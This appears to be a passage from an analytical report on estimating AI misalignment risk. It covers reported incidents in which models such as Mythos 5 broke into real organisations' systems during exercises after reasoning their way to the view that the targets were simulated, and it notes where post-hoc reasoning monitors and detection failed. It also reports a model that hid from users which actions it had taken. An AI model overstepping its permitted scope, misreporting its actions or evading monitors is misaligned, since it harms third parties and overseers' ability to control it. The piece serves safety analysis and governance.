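In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment on the AISI incident. They edited the summary from which the model resumed its work, adding up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. With all 16, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every replay, although it usually answered, when asked separately, that attacking would harm a real person. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" stopped it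 in 22 of 25 replays.

The researchers also collected 15 invalid reasons that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. For example, Mythos 5 often cited the project's file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers' projects contain one. All 15 reasons favoured the conclusion that let the model continue. Mythos 5 gave more of them than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability is a poor explanation.

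The source of the bias is less clear. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training favoured models whose reasoning reaches whatever conclusion helps them finish a task, but they call their evidence indirect. Anthropic found biased reasoning in its training runs, but the rate did not rise as training went on, which is evidence that the training tasks did not directly reward such reasoning. Anthropic could not identify a single root cause.

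The case for narrow task pursuit is stronger. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task in any of its four cases and no attempt to evade oversight. The early Opus 4.6 tried to abort, then tried seven more times. When Anthropic gave the research model a command for ending a broken task without penalty, the model used it in every replay within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. A model that wanted access to other people's systems for its own purposes would have had a reason to continue.

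The incidents therefore mainly raise the estimate of P(H | not M), the chance of harm from a model with no lasting harmful goal, at least when the harm is a break-in rather than a catastrophe. In Anthropic's August formula, such conduct counts as known misalignment.

The incidents have a smaller effect on P(M), the chance of harmful goals, and they provide evidence in both directions. A model patiently hiding harmful goals would have had good reason not to break into a stranger's database during a recorded test, so the incidents are slight evidence against that kind of goal. But Anthropic's pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment this severe. If they could miss something so conspicuous, their clean results are weaker evidence that nothing else is wrong.

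Anthropic also used tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. In 19% of the actions where Mythos 5 described its environment as simulated, the translations contained some indication that the environment was real. The translations can contain false information, and Anthropic considers the result inconclusive. If the result is right, the model's written reasoning left out something its overseers needed to know.

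### Trying and succeeding

A count of incidents doesn't separate a model's willingness to do harm from its ability to reach the point where it could. To study this behavior more widely, Järviniemi and colleagues tested eight models on 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges. They recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise and, when it didn't, the main reason it gave.

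| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason for not proceeding |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

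Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both scored zero, but for opposite reasons. GPT-5.5 held back mainly because it predicted that the attack would fail, so its score is evidence about its ability but weak evidence of what a more capable model with the same tendencies would do. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may partly explain why attempts became more common from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

The zero for Opus 5.5 has another weakness. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs, but the later Claude models did so much more often. The researchers therefore cannot tell how much of the improvement comes from better conduct and how much from better recognition of tests. GPT-6 Astra's figure could instead be too high. In 89% of its runs, the model stated that the results it was receiving were fabricated, so it may have attacked more freely than it would in a real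 setting.

The rates also depend heavily on the scenario. In Anthropic's simulation, where the only solution lay outside the permitted scope, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 each did so about 30% of the time. In AISI's scenarios, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 had rates of 1% or less. The two studies counted different actions, but the gap is too wide to treat either figure as a model's general tendency to attempt harm.

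In all four of Anthropic's cases, a model succeeded in getting into somebody else's system. Anthropic studied three of the cases closely. According to its tests, the cyber classifiers on Claude Fable 5, a released model, would have blocked all three, and the classifiers that guard autonomous work in Anthropic's coding product would have blocked two. The incidents therefore overstate the chance of success when customers use the models. They are a better guide to the chance during testing and research, where staff sometimes switch such protections off.

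In AISI's case, the most serious attempts failed, but AISI says that the margin was sometimes narrow and depended on human vigilance, and that no technical barrier would reliably stop a more capable agent. A less careful maintainer might have accepted the code.

Nine runs in 43 is 21%. If the runs had been independent, a true rate from about 11% to 35% would fit that result reasonably well. These runs provide less information than 43 independent trials would, because one agent left public messages for others working on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing accounts it had set up, and later agents found and used them. This sharing also makes success more likely, since a later attempt could start where an earlier one had stopped.

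### Would the developer have noticed?

Much of Anthropic's August argument depends on the company noticing if its models behaved dangerously. Mowshowitz replies that it had already failed to notice. Its models had unintended internet access about 141,000 times and hacked real organisations in three incidents, and the company found out only through a retrospective review prompted by OpenAI's disclosure. Mowshowitz asks whether Anthropic can be sure it would notice something worse. The fourth case makes it harder to be sure, because it went undiscovered for about seven months and then a search for exactly that kind of event missed it.

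Claim 1 of the August report, about covert capabilities, could still be entirely correct, because this objection does not show that the models can hide what they do. But the incidents weaken the inference from "the model would leave signs" to "we would see them", because for months nobody read the signs.

Better monitoring can fix part of this. Anthropic found that its new monitors for blocking actions as they happen reliably catch such conduct. But the new monitors it tested for reviewing a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated.

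The bias that led Mythos 5 to attack real systems also produced a written record in which the attack looked harmless, so one fault made harm more likely and detection less likely. This can happen without the model having covert skill or any intention to deceive.

AISI noticed the unsanctioned actions sooner. They took place between 25 and 28 July, and on the morning of the 28th the institute's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. Staff ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. But the institute had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. One method the agent happened to use triggered the alert, and another might have taken longer to detect.

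The missed detections weaken Anthropic's overall case more for some kinds of misalignment than for others. Mowshowitz considers the company "pretty blind", but still thinks it would probably know if a model were pervasively misaligned, since the signs would be everywhere. There is more doubt about whether it would detect conduct that appears only in unusual conditions. All four cases arose in such conditions, and Anthropic says it had never tested a model on a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no intended solution within its scope. Such doubts helped raise Anthropic's August rating.

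### What a lack of incidents is worth

A record without incidents is evidence of alignment only to the extent that someone would have noticed harmful conduct. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its model has a dangerous tendency, and an 80% chance that a model with that tendency would have acted on it by now. If the developer had a 90% chance of noticing such an act and has seen none, the chance that the model has the tendency falls to about 7%. With only a 10% chance of noticing, it falls only to about 19%.

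Anthropic's scan of 481 million transcripts is much better evidence than a lack of reported incidents, because the company actively searched and the scan found all four known cases again. But four is a small sample. A scan with only a 50% chance of catching each case would still find all four about one time in sixteen. The scan's first stage also selected transcripts for signs of internet access. A model that quietly underperformed on safety research, or planted a flaw in the company's own code, could have done so without leaving such signs. The scan is therefore reassuring about attacks over the internet but provides very little evidence about several other pathways in Anthropic's risk report.

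Failed or minor attempts reveal just as little about rare catastrophes. Across Anthropic's cases and AISI's, models took harmful or unsanctioned action in 17 runs, and none led to a catastrophe. Even if one in six such runs led to a catastrophe, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 17. Nobody thinks the true rate is anywhere near that high, but that judgment is based on what the models were trying to do and what they had access to, and hardly at all on the count. The models were also looking for a piece of data in an exercise, so their results are weak evidence about how a model would fare if it had a much larger aim and had planned for it.

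The incidents also don't show how often models would behave this way in ordinary use. In every case, somebody had asked the model to hack something, and the usual safeguards were off. Anthropic believes the same conduct is unlikely when nobody has asked for a cyberattack, while AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely it is in other settings. At least one factor, the model's belief that it is in a simulation, also occurs outside tests. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI figure that models showed this belief in 0.76% of the company's internal deployment traffic, where the work was real. They advise evaluators to treat harmful conduct as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model says its environment isn't real.

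## Which decisions can rest on the conditional claim?

A conditional claim is enough to settle a decision when the choice would be the same for every credible probability of harmful goals. Suppose two managers are deciding whether to let a model run experiments on their company's computing cluster. One puts the probability that it has harmful goals at 0.1%, and the other at 30%. If a model with harmful goals could do almost nothing with this access, both managers should say yes without needing to resolve their disagreement. If it could easily use the access to copy itself out of the company, both should probably say no. Between these extremes, the right choice depends on how likely harmful goals are, which the managers can't learn from evidence about the safeguards.

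### The break-even chance of harmful goals

Let B be the benefit of going ahead and L the loss if the harm happens, in the same units. The expected loss from deliberate harm is P(M) × P(H | M) × L. If that is the only cost, going ahead is worthwhile on average when

P(M) < B / (P(H | M) × L)

The right-hand side is the break-even chance of harmful goals. Suppose the access would save $1 million of staff time and the harm would cost $10 billion, so in millions of dollars B is 1 and L is 10,000. If a model with harmful goals would have a 1% chance of success, the break-even chance is 1%. The first manager should go ahead and the second should refuse, even though they agree about the safeguards. If the chance of success is 0.01%, the break-even chance is 100%, and even someone nearly certain that the model has harmful goals could allow the access.

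| Chance of success | Break-even chance of harmful goals | Manager who believes 0.1% | Manager who believes 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.05% | Refuses | Refuses |
| 1% | 1% | Goes ahead | Refuses |
| 0.1% | 10% | Goes ahead | Refuses |
| 0.01% | 100% | Goes ahead | Goes ahead |

The managers agree if the chance of success is above 10% or below about 0.03%. A conditional claim can therefore settle a decision if the chance it gives is either high enough or low enough.

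Harm from a model without harmful goals adds P(not M) × P(H | not M) × L to the expected loss. It is simplest to subtract this amount from the benefit first. If the chance of such harm is 0.005%, this leaves about half of the $1 million. If a model with harmful goals has a 1% chance of success, the break-even chance that the model has such goals then falls from 1% to about 0.5%.

All these probabilities refer to the harm that the decision adds. A model already in use at the company can do some damage with its current access, and refusing to give it more doesn't change that. L also has to include losses to people outside the company, who may get none of the benefit.

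People who agree about the chance of success may still disagree about L. Someone who thinks the harm could cause human extinction might value the loss at ten million times the benefit. A 0.01% chance of success then gives a break-even chance of only 0.1%. The same evidence could be enough for a decision that risks a spoiled experiment but not for one that might risk extinction.

### Conditional risk in physical security

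People who protect nuclear sites have used a similar approach for decades. Much of the published work comes from Sandia National Laboratories, which develops security systems for the US Department of Energy. Biringer and Danneels, in *Risk Assessment Methodology for Protecting Our Critical Physical Infrastructures*, give the basic formula, which has the same three parts as the terrorism formula that Cox criticised:

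risk = P(attack) × (1 − P(system effectiveness)) × consequence

System effectiveness is the probability that the alarms, barriers and guards defeat an attack, so the attacker's chance of success is one minus that probability.

Analysts often assume that the attack happens, which sets P(attack) to 1, and call the result "conditional risk". Durán, Wyss and colleagues explain in *Risk-Informed Management of Enterprise Security* that analysts do this because attacks on many high-consequence sites are so rare that statistical estimates of their probability are highly uncertain. Roehrig, Snell and Bhardwaj (2007), in *Integrated PE Tool (IPET)*, leave out the consequence as well and write conditional risk as one minus system effectiveness.

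The condition here is an actual attack, so the nearest equivalent for AI is the chance of success given an attempt, not given harmful goals alone.

Site owners use the analysis to decide whether one target has enough protection against one specified type of attacker. The Department of Energy's *Asset Protection Analysis Guide* (2008) describes a simplified version. In one fictional example, a site keeps secret weapons parts in canisters of radioactive waste that are too large for an approved container. The analyst compares how well this arrangement and a vault-type room, which would meet the rules, protect against thieves starting with each of three levels of access. If the canisters are less secure than the room, the analyst works out what extra protection would make up the difference. Nobody has to estimate how likely a theft is. Local information can make the assumed attacker more specific,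 but the guide says analysts should not use it to reduce the threat.

Owners can also use conditional risk to choose between improvements at one site. Roehrig and colleagues ask how best to spend $3 million on a physical security system and whether to buy technology or pay for more staff.

Owners can't determine how much to spend in total from conditional risk alone. Garcia (2007), in *Design and Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems*, leaves managers to balance the system's effectiveness against the resources available. The National Research Council's *Understanding and Managing Risk in Security Systems* (2011) concludes that no risk method can determine what the Energy Department's nuclear security should cost, and that the government must decide, partly on nontechnical grounds, how much risk to accept.

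It is also a poor way to rank sites. Durán and colleagues point out that system effectiveness is very sensitive to small changes in the attacker near the point where the defences fail, and insensitive elsewhere. If the analyst assumes six attackers, a site that can defeat five will score badly and one that can defeat seven will score well, though they are almost equally strong. A site that can defeat twenty may score hardly better than the one that can defeat seven.

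Setting P(attack) to 1 removes only one of the difficult estimates. The National Research Council advised against using probabilistic risk assessment to design security for the nuclear weapons complex, mainly because there was no comprehensive basis for identifying the strategies attackers might use or estimating how likely each was to succeed. Conditional risk still depends directly on the likelihood of success, which a developer can't reliably estimate if its testers have missed the best way to sabotage its systems.

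*Frequency of attack and the safeguards and security risk evaluation process*, a conference paper from the 1990s, responds to proposals to put a low frequency of attack into the Energy Department's risk equation. It argues that attacks on American nuclear sites are unlikely because the protection deters people who would otherwise be interested in attacking. If so, a site that relaxed its protection because attacks were rare would remove the reason they are rare. AI developers could make the same mistake by removing monitoring because a model has a good record, when the model has harmful goals and behaves well only because it expects the monitoring to catch it.

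Some analysts keep a rough measure of the threat. Biringer (2007), in *Security Risk Assessment*, scores each group of attackers on its capability, history and intent, and how attractive it finds the target, but calls the result a relative score, not a probability. Wyss (2022), in *Risk Informed Management of Enterprise Security (RIMES)*, accepts that the probability of attack is useful for short-term protection, when intelligence identifies a likely target, but objects to using it for long-term decisions because the probability can change dramatically overnight. An AI developer could similarly design its safeguards without relying on an estimate of P(M), but respond immediately if it finds signs of harmful goals in a particular model.

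### Granting access

The break-even test works well for decisions about access because a company can divide access into smaller permissions. Suppose administrator rights on the cluster would give a model with harmful goals a 2% chance of causing the $10 billion harm, while permission to run jobs in a sandbox would give it a 0.005% chance. With the full $1 million benefit, the break-even chance of harmful goals is 0.5% for administrator rights, so the two managers disagree.

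But suppose the sandbox provides 90% of the benefit. Both managers can approve it, because the benefit exceeds the expected loss even if the model certainly has harmful goals. Administrator rights would then add only $100,000 of benefit, but would raise a harmful model's chance of success by nearly two percentage points. They are worth granting only if the chance that the model has harmful goals is below about 0.05%. Both managers think the chance is higher, so both should refuse the rights, even though they still disagree about the model.

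The reassuring half of METR's spring 2026 finding was that agents could not make a rogue deployment highly robust. While the finding was current, it helped the case for giving agents access that could lead to serious harm only through a large deployment that survived a determined response. It did not support access that would let an agent do irreversible damage within a few hours.

### Choosing which safeguard to strengthen

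When a company compares safeguards against the same harmful goals, it often doesn't need to know how likely those goals are. The expected harm that a safeguard prevents is

P(M) × reduction in P(H | M) × L

Suppose a model with harmful goals has a 4% chance of success. Better monitoring would cut it to 2%, and a rule that two people must approve certain actions would cut it to 1%. If the two measures cost the same, the approval rule is the better choice for any value of P(M) above zero, because it prevents 1.5 times as much expected harm as monitoring. The company still needs P(M) to decide whether either measure is worth buying.

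Comparing the rule with protection against accidents also requires P(M). Suppose the same money could instead cut the chance that a model without harmful goals causes harm, from 0.05% to 0.02%. If this did nothing to stop a model with harmful goals, it would be the better purchase when P(M) is below about 1%.

P(M) cancels only if it refers to the same kind of misalignment in both cases. Pervasive misalignment and misalignment with a rare trigger may have very different probabilities, so a company can't compare a safeguard against one with a safeguard against the other only by how each affects the chance of success.

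The company should also check whether a safeguard blocks the easiest route to serious harm. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of causing serious harm by planting a backdoor and a 1% chance of causing the same harm by stealing the weights. If it can recognise which route is more likely to work and will make only one attempt, making theft impossible doesn't reduce the risk. Durán and colleagues similarly warn that fixing one physical attack scenario may achieve nothing while easier and more damaging ones remain.

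Focusing on the attempt can also make people overlook cheaper measures. Wyss, Darby and colleagues (2006) argue in *Risk-Based Decision Approaches for Safeguards and Security Management* that decisions based only on system effectiveness neglect the other parts of the risk equation, which may offer more cost-effective improvements. They also discuss "last resort" measures that would make a site or asset unusable for a long time in the event of an extreme attack. For an AI developer, secure backups might reduce the damage from sabotage without making it harder to carry out. Halving L doubles the break-even chance of harmful goals, just as halving the chance of success does.

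### Deciding when to assess again

Companies can use the conditional claim to choose the capability level that triggers a new assessment. The two managers in the example stop agreeing to go ahead when the chance of success reaches about 0.03%. If that chance doubles every three months and an assessment takes three months, the company should start the next one when the chance reaches about 0.017%. It doesn't need to first settle what the model's goals are, because the trigger commits it only to another assessment, which costs far less than the possible harm.

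In practice, a company can't continuously measure the model's chance of success, so it would have to monitor something related, such as the model's score on tests of stealth or sabotage. The chance of success may also stay near zero until the model can almost defeat the safeguards, then rise sharply. Good results for the defences this month may therefore give little warning of failures next month.

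Sandia's alternative measure suggests a better way to set the trigger. For each target, Durán and colleagues estimate how difficult a successful attack would be, which includes identifying the least capable attacker with a reasonably high chance of success. An AI developer could do something similar by giving its testers more and more help until they beat the safeguards, then setting the trigger well below that level of help. Wyss argues that the difficulty of an attack changes more slowly and predictably than its likelihood. For an AI developer, that stability applies only to the target, because the model's own abilities can change with every release.

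### Giving an outside reviewer something to check

A reviewer can test a specific conditional claim without determining the model's goals. Suppose a company reports that skilled testers, with the same permissions as the model and a week to prepare, failed to disable its monitoring in 300 attempts. The reviewer can inspect the permissions, repeat some of the attempts or bring in stronger testers. A claim that the model has no harmful goals is much harder to check. In 2024, Balesni and colleagues considered the science behind arguments for that claim too immature to make them the core of a safety case.

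The reviewer's independence matters as well as the claim. In METR's pilot, the companies approved which non-public information METR could disclose, but they could not approve or reject the final industry report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication and, in response, made only minor edits to correct or add information. It also said that the report noted every company redaction that was important to its conclusions. METR decided which redactions were important, so readers still had to trust its judgement about evidence they could not see.

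### When the chance of success is not low enough

A chance of success that sounds small may still leave the decision open. If B is 1 and L is 10,000, the 0.75% chance of success in the invented safety case from Balesni and colleagues gives a break-even chance of harmful goals of about 1.3%. Allowing for doubt about the safeguards' assumptions raises the chance of success to about 5.7% and lowers the break-even chance to about 0.18%. Many reasonable people could put the chance of harmful goals above or below either break-even figure.

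Testing alone can rarely establish a much lower chance. If testers make n independent attempts and all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/n at the usual 95% confidence level. Three hundred failed attempts are therefore consistent with a success rate of 1%. Ruling out anything above 0.01% would take about 30,000 failed attempts, by testers as good as the model. A company that claims such a low figure also needs arguments about what the model cannot do, or about several barriers that would not fail together.

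An estimate that assumes harmful goals can make a modest chance of success look safer than it is. Suppose a company has a 99% chance of understanding its safeguards properly, in which case a model with harmful goals would have a 0.01% chance of success. In the other 1% of cases, the model's chance would be 9%. The average is 0.1%, so giving the model access would appear to break even at a 10% chance of harmful goals. If the overall chance of harmful goals is 1%, access appears worthwhile, with an expected loss of $100,000 for a benefit of $1 million.

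But suppose harmful goals have a 0.5% chance of arising if the company understands its safeguards and a 50% chance if it doesn't. The overall chance of harmful goals is still about 1%, but the expected loss is now about $4.5 million, so the company should refuse.

The strictest version of the test avoids this problem. If the stipulated chance of success multiplied by L is less than B, deliberate harm can't make the decision bad on average, however the two chances are related. This is because the chance that a model has harmful goals and succeeds can't exceed its average chance of success when we assume from the start that it has them.

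But that average has to include the company's doubts about its own understanding. A 1% chance of a misunderstanding that would let the model succeed half the time adds 0.5 percentage points, which is fifty times the 0.01% the managers needed. Barriers that work whether or not the company understands the model, such as having no network connection, can help keep the figure low. Someone has to check that these barriers are in place, because Claude models attacked outside organisations during misconfigured tests that were supposed to have no internet access.

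### When the decision covers more than the claim

Even a perfect defence against deliberate sabotage can't justify a decision if the expected loss from accidents alone exceeds the benefit. Suppose the access gives a model without harmful goals a 0.02% chance of causing the $10 billion harm. The expected loss is then $2 million, twice the benefit, without counting any risk from harmful goals. The attacks that came to light in summer 2026 had no apparent hidden goal behind them, which suggests that the risk from models without harmful goals may not be small.

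A claim about one deployment may also fail to support a decision about many, because the others may differ from it. Having more deployments doesn't by itself change the break-even point, since a thousand similar deployments multiply both the benefit and the expected loss by about a thousand. Suppose, though, that a company tests one deployment, finds a 0.01% chance that a model with harmful goals would succeed in causing harm, and then approves a thousand deployments. If 990 are like the tested one but ten have no working monitoring and a 5% chance of success, the average chance is about 0.06%. The break-even chance of harmful goals then falls from 100% to about 17%, and the ten unmonitored deployments account for more than four-fifths of the expected loss from deliberate harm.

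Scale matters if the company has set a limit on the total chance of catastrophe. If a model with harmful goals made an independent attempt in each of the thousand deployments, and each attempt had only a 0.01% chance of success, the model would have about a 9.5% chance of succeeding at least once. If it could compare the deployments, it could raise that chance further by concentrating on the weakest.

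Physical security has no simple solution to this problem either. Durán and colleagues write that analysts can't add up conditional risks to get a total, because attackers choose between scenarios. Good protection at one site may lead them to attack another, possibly one the analysts never considered.

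## Which decisions need the overall figure?

A company needs an overall figure when it compares the risk from harmful goals with something that doesn't depend on those goals, such as the model's benefits, the danger of misuse or another use for the same money. A claim about safeguards alone is rarely enough to decide such a comparison.

### Is development worth the risk?

Leading AI companies have disagreed in public about whether to slow down. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), OpenAI paused some model work over safety concerns in August 2026, days after Anthropic insisted its own safety measures were solid enough for it to continue.

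Anthropic had already made a general case for continuing in its February 2026 risk report. It judged that risks were low for each of its priority threats and concluded that its development and deployment to date "pass a societal cost-benefit test". The main benefit it claims is being able to promote especially beneficial uses of AI, work out safety practices that competitors can copy, and inform governments and the public about what AI can do, in ways that a less advanced company could not.

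To check this conclusion, a reader would need the risk and the benefits in similar units. Suppose a catastrophe would kill a billion people. If "low" means one chance in a million, the expected toll is 1,000 deaths, which a modest contribution to medicine could outweigh. If it means one chance in a thousand, the expected toll is a million deaths. Anthropic doesn't give a total for the benefits either. Its examples include discounts of 70% to 75% for nonprofits, and research tools that more than 10,000 scientists had used in the previous 28 days.

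Describing the risk in words could still be enough if the benefits clearly exceeded the harm at the highest risk that description could cover. Anthropic would then need to say how high the risk could go before development failed this test, and its February conclusion gives no such limit. The company writes that it may have to rely more on its account of the benefits if risks rise. Its misalignment rating rose in August, so readers now have more reason to ask for the limit.

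By building powerful models, Anthropic may also help other developers build theirs sooner, perhaps with weaker safeguards, and this effect could outweigh everything else in the comparison. The company considers it unclear whether faster progress raises or lowers risk overall. Faster progress could leave less time to study moderately capable systems and pass regulation, but it could also preserve democracies' lead over authoritarian states. Anthropic calls this a meaningful caveat to its findings of low risk. It is a larger problem for the cost-benefit test than for the ratings, because it is unclear whether to count the effect as a harm or a benefit.

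### Marginal and absolute risk

The result also depends on what would happen if the company stopped. For each threat, Anthropic discusses both marginal risk, the risk its systems add to that from other developers' systems, and absolute risk, the risk the whole industry would impose if every developer had similar models and practices.

Marginal risk suits a decision that one company makes alone, but the company should then count only marginal benefits too. Anthropic does this by counting only the benefits it adds beyond those of the industry as a whole. A government writing rules for everyone is better served by absolute risk. Using absolute risk also helps avoid a situation where all developers continue because each sees that stopping alone would change little.

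The gap between a model's own risk and its marginal risk, meaning what it adds to the risk from other models, can be much wider for misuse than for loss of control. Someone who wants help with a weapon needs only one willing model, so the tenth model with the same weakness adds little risk. But each developer's model is a separate place where harmful goals could arise. If five developers each have an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 4.9%. If one developer stops, the chance falls to about 3.9%, so that developer's marginal risk is nearly its full 1%. A company therefore can't excuse much of its loss-of-control risk by pointing out that others would continue.

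However, these risks may not be independent. If all five developers train their models in the same way, the same flaw could produce harmful goals in all of them. In the extreme case, where either all five models cause a catastrophe or none does, the chance of at least one catastrophe stays at 1% even if one developer withdraws. Estimating marginal risk therefore requires judging both how likely harmful goals are and whether they would appear in several companies' models at once.

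### Comparing loss of control with misuse and accidents

In February, Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage by its models as "very low but not negligible". It gave the same rating to the risk of its models helping someone make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, and rated the risk from new kinds as low, with substantial uncertainty. The company says it prioritises threats based partly on a combination of likelihood and potential damage. It sometimes roughly estimates expected damages and sometimes reasons informally.

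Comparing the risk of sabotage by a model with the risk of misuse by people requires the overall figure for sabotage. Some people certainly want to cause mass harm, so anyone estimating the risk of misuse can more or less assume a motive and ask how much the model would help. For sabotage, whether the model has a motive is one of the main uncertainties. Suppose people have a 0.1% chance of using a model to cause a certain disaster, and a model with harmful goals would have a 5% chance of causing the same disaster itself. Sabotage looks fifty times as dangerous, but the two risks are equal if the chance that the model has harmful goals is 2%, and misuse is the greater risk if that chance is lower. A company that compared 5% with 0.1% would spend too much on preventing sabotage and too little on preventing misuse.

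The harms must also be comparable. Sabotage of safety research does most of its damage by making a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic reasons that if sabotage increased that likelihood by half, its expected harm would be about half that of the catastrophic risks it makes worse. This puts sabotage on the same scale as the other threats, but an error in estimating those threats carries over into the estimate for sabotage.

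Comparing deliberate harm with accidents also requires the overall figure, because the less likely a model is to have harmful goals, the more weight should go to P(H | not M), the risk if it doesn't have them.

### Preventing harmful goals or limiting their effects

A developer can reduce the risk of deliberate harm by making harmful goals less likely or by making a model with such goals less likely to cause harm. Leaving accidents aside, the risk is P(M) × P(H | M). Cutting P(M) by one percentage point lowers it by 0.01 × P(H | M), and cutting P(H | M) by one percentage point lowers it by 0.01 × P(M). The value of reducing either probability therefore depends on the size of the other.

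| Situation | Chance of harmful goals | Chance of success | Risk | Saved by one point off the chance of goals | Saved by one point off the chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted model, weak safeguards | 2% | 50% | 1% | 0.5 points | 0.02 points |
| Distrusted model, strong safeguards | 50% | 2% | 1% | 0.02 points | 0.5 points |
| Moderate on both | 10% | 10% | 1% | 0.1 points | 0.1 points |

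In the first row, taking one point off the chance of harmful goals reduces risk more than taking one point off the chance of success, even though the company's weak point is its safeguards. This is because one point is half of a 2% chance but only a small part of a 50% chance. The two reductions are unlikely to cost the same, however. If the money needed to take one point off the chance of harmful goals could instead cut the chance of success from 50% to 10%, it would reduce risk by 40 × 0.02, or 0.8 points, rather than 0.5. The company should then spend it on safeguards.

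Comparing proportions is an easier way to reach the same answer. Halving either factor halves the risk, so the better investment is the one that cuts its own factor by the larger share. This comparison doesn't require the current level of P(M), but it does require an estimate of the share of P(M) that a change in training would remove, and there is little direct evidence for that. Testers can measure a new monitor's effect by attacking a system hundreds of times with and without it, but a company trains only a few frontier models and can't count how many of them have hidden goals.

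A model without harmful goals can still cause harm by accident, so lowering P(M) by one percentage point reduces overall risk by 0.01 × [P(H | M) − P(H | not M)]. In the second row of the table, a 0.5% chance of accidental harm would shrink that reduction from 0.02 to 0.015 percentage points.

Some safeguards also reduce both deliberate and accidental harm. A system that blocks destructive commands works the same way whether the model issues them on purpose or by mistake. If it lowers the chance of harm by 0.2 points in both cases, it lowers overall risk by 0.2 points, whatever the probability of harmful goals, P(M). A company that cannot agree on P(M) has a good reason to adopt such safeguards first.

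Reductions in risk from different teams can't simply be added together, because each team's progress leaves less risk for the other to remove. Suppose the overall risk is 1%. If one team halves the chance that a model has harmful goals, and another halves the chance that a model with such goals succeeds, either change alone would cut the risk by 0.5 percentage points. Together they would cut it by 0.75 points, which is less than the 1 point you get by adding the two reductions.

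The average chance of success can also mislead, since an alignment programme may prevent mainly the harmful goals that were easiest to contain. Suppose the 10% chance of harmful goals consists of a 6% chance of crude misalignment, which has a 5% chance of success, and a 4% chance of subtle misalignment, which has a 40% chance. The average chance of success is 19%. If a programme cuts the chance of crude misalignment by five percentage points, overall risk would seem to fall by 5 × 0.19, or 0.95 points, but it actually falls by 5 × 0.05, or 0.25 points. Cutting the chance of subtle misalignment by one point would reduce overall risk by 0.4 points.

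Companies invest in both. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) announces more secure research environments, wider monitoring of chains of thought, and further alignment research. Only the alignment research is mainly meant to prevent harmful goals. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%. The same computing power could run many alignment experiments. Whether monitoring is the better use of it depends on P(M) and on how many accidents the monitoring would also stop.

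### A release stopped by evidence about propensity

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*; Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). It was better than its predecessors at finishing hard tasks without help, but Jain explained in an interview that it had regressed in two areas (Zeff, 2026). It was more deceptive, in that it wasn't always honest with users about which actions it had taken. It also pressed ahead without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

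These findings describe what the model tended to do, and none of them requires a lasting harmful goal. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) gives a more ordinary explanation, which is that the model had become more persistent and OpenAI had to balance that against unauthorised behaviour. Showing that a scheming model could not defeat OpenAI's safeguards would have been little help, because users would still have received false accounts of what the model had done.

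OpenAI also didn't need a precise estimate to tell whether the risk had increased. The new model was more capable than its predecessor and behaved worse, and both changes increase the risk if the safeguards and uses stay the same. OpenAI did have to judge whether the benefits justified the added risk, but the benefits at stake were limited. It would lose much less by giving up one release than by giving up development, because it planned to turn to future models that it expected to be even more capable.

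In the same months, the company's decisions about training relied more on safeguards. After its models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks to strengthen isolation, monitoring and alignment training. It held back some larger runs for longer and restarted one on 28 August, under new safety and security requirements. In September it again paused training of its most advanced models, after agents exceeded their instructions, including by accessing government websites without authorisation. NPR reports that OpenAI would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

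One reason to use different tests at these two stages is that a developer can't fully assess a model's tendencies before training it, but can test how it behaves once it exists. While those tendencies form, the developer has to depend on containment. OpenAI now requires models like GPT-6 Astra to pass an alignment evaluation before staff can use them internally, which moves the test of tendencies closer to the end of training.

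### What the rules ask for

European and American rules on frontier AI mostly let developers choose how to express risk. None of the three main ones requires a numerical probability of loss of control.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) comes closest to requiring an overall figure. Companies that sign it commit to estimating the probability and severity of each systemic risk, meaning a large-scale risk specific to the most capable models. Loss of control is a risk they must always consider. The estimate is of overall risk, but it can be in words. The Code's examples include a score of "moderate", a combination of "unlikely" and "high" impact, and a percentage range multiplied by a range of damages in euros.

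To decide what risk is acceptable, signatories must set measurable risk tiers defined by the model's capabilities. They may also include its propensities or an estimate of overall risk, but they don't have to. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, explains that providers then compare their estimates with these tiers. So a company must estimate the probability of harm, but the limit it promises not to exceed without further safeguards may depend only on the model's capabilities.

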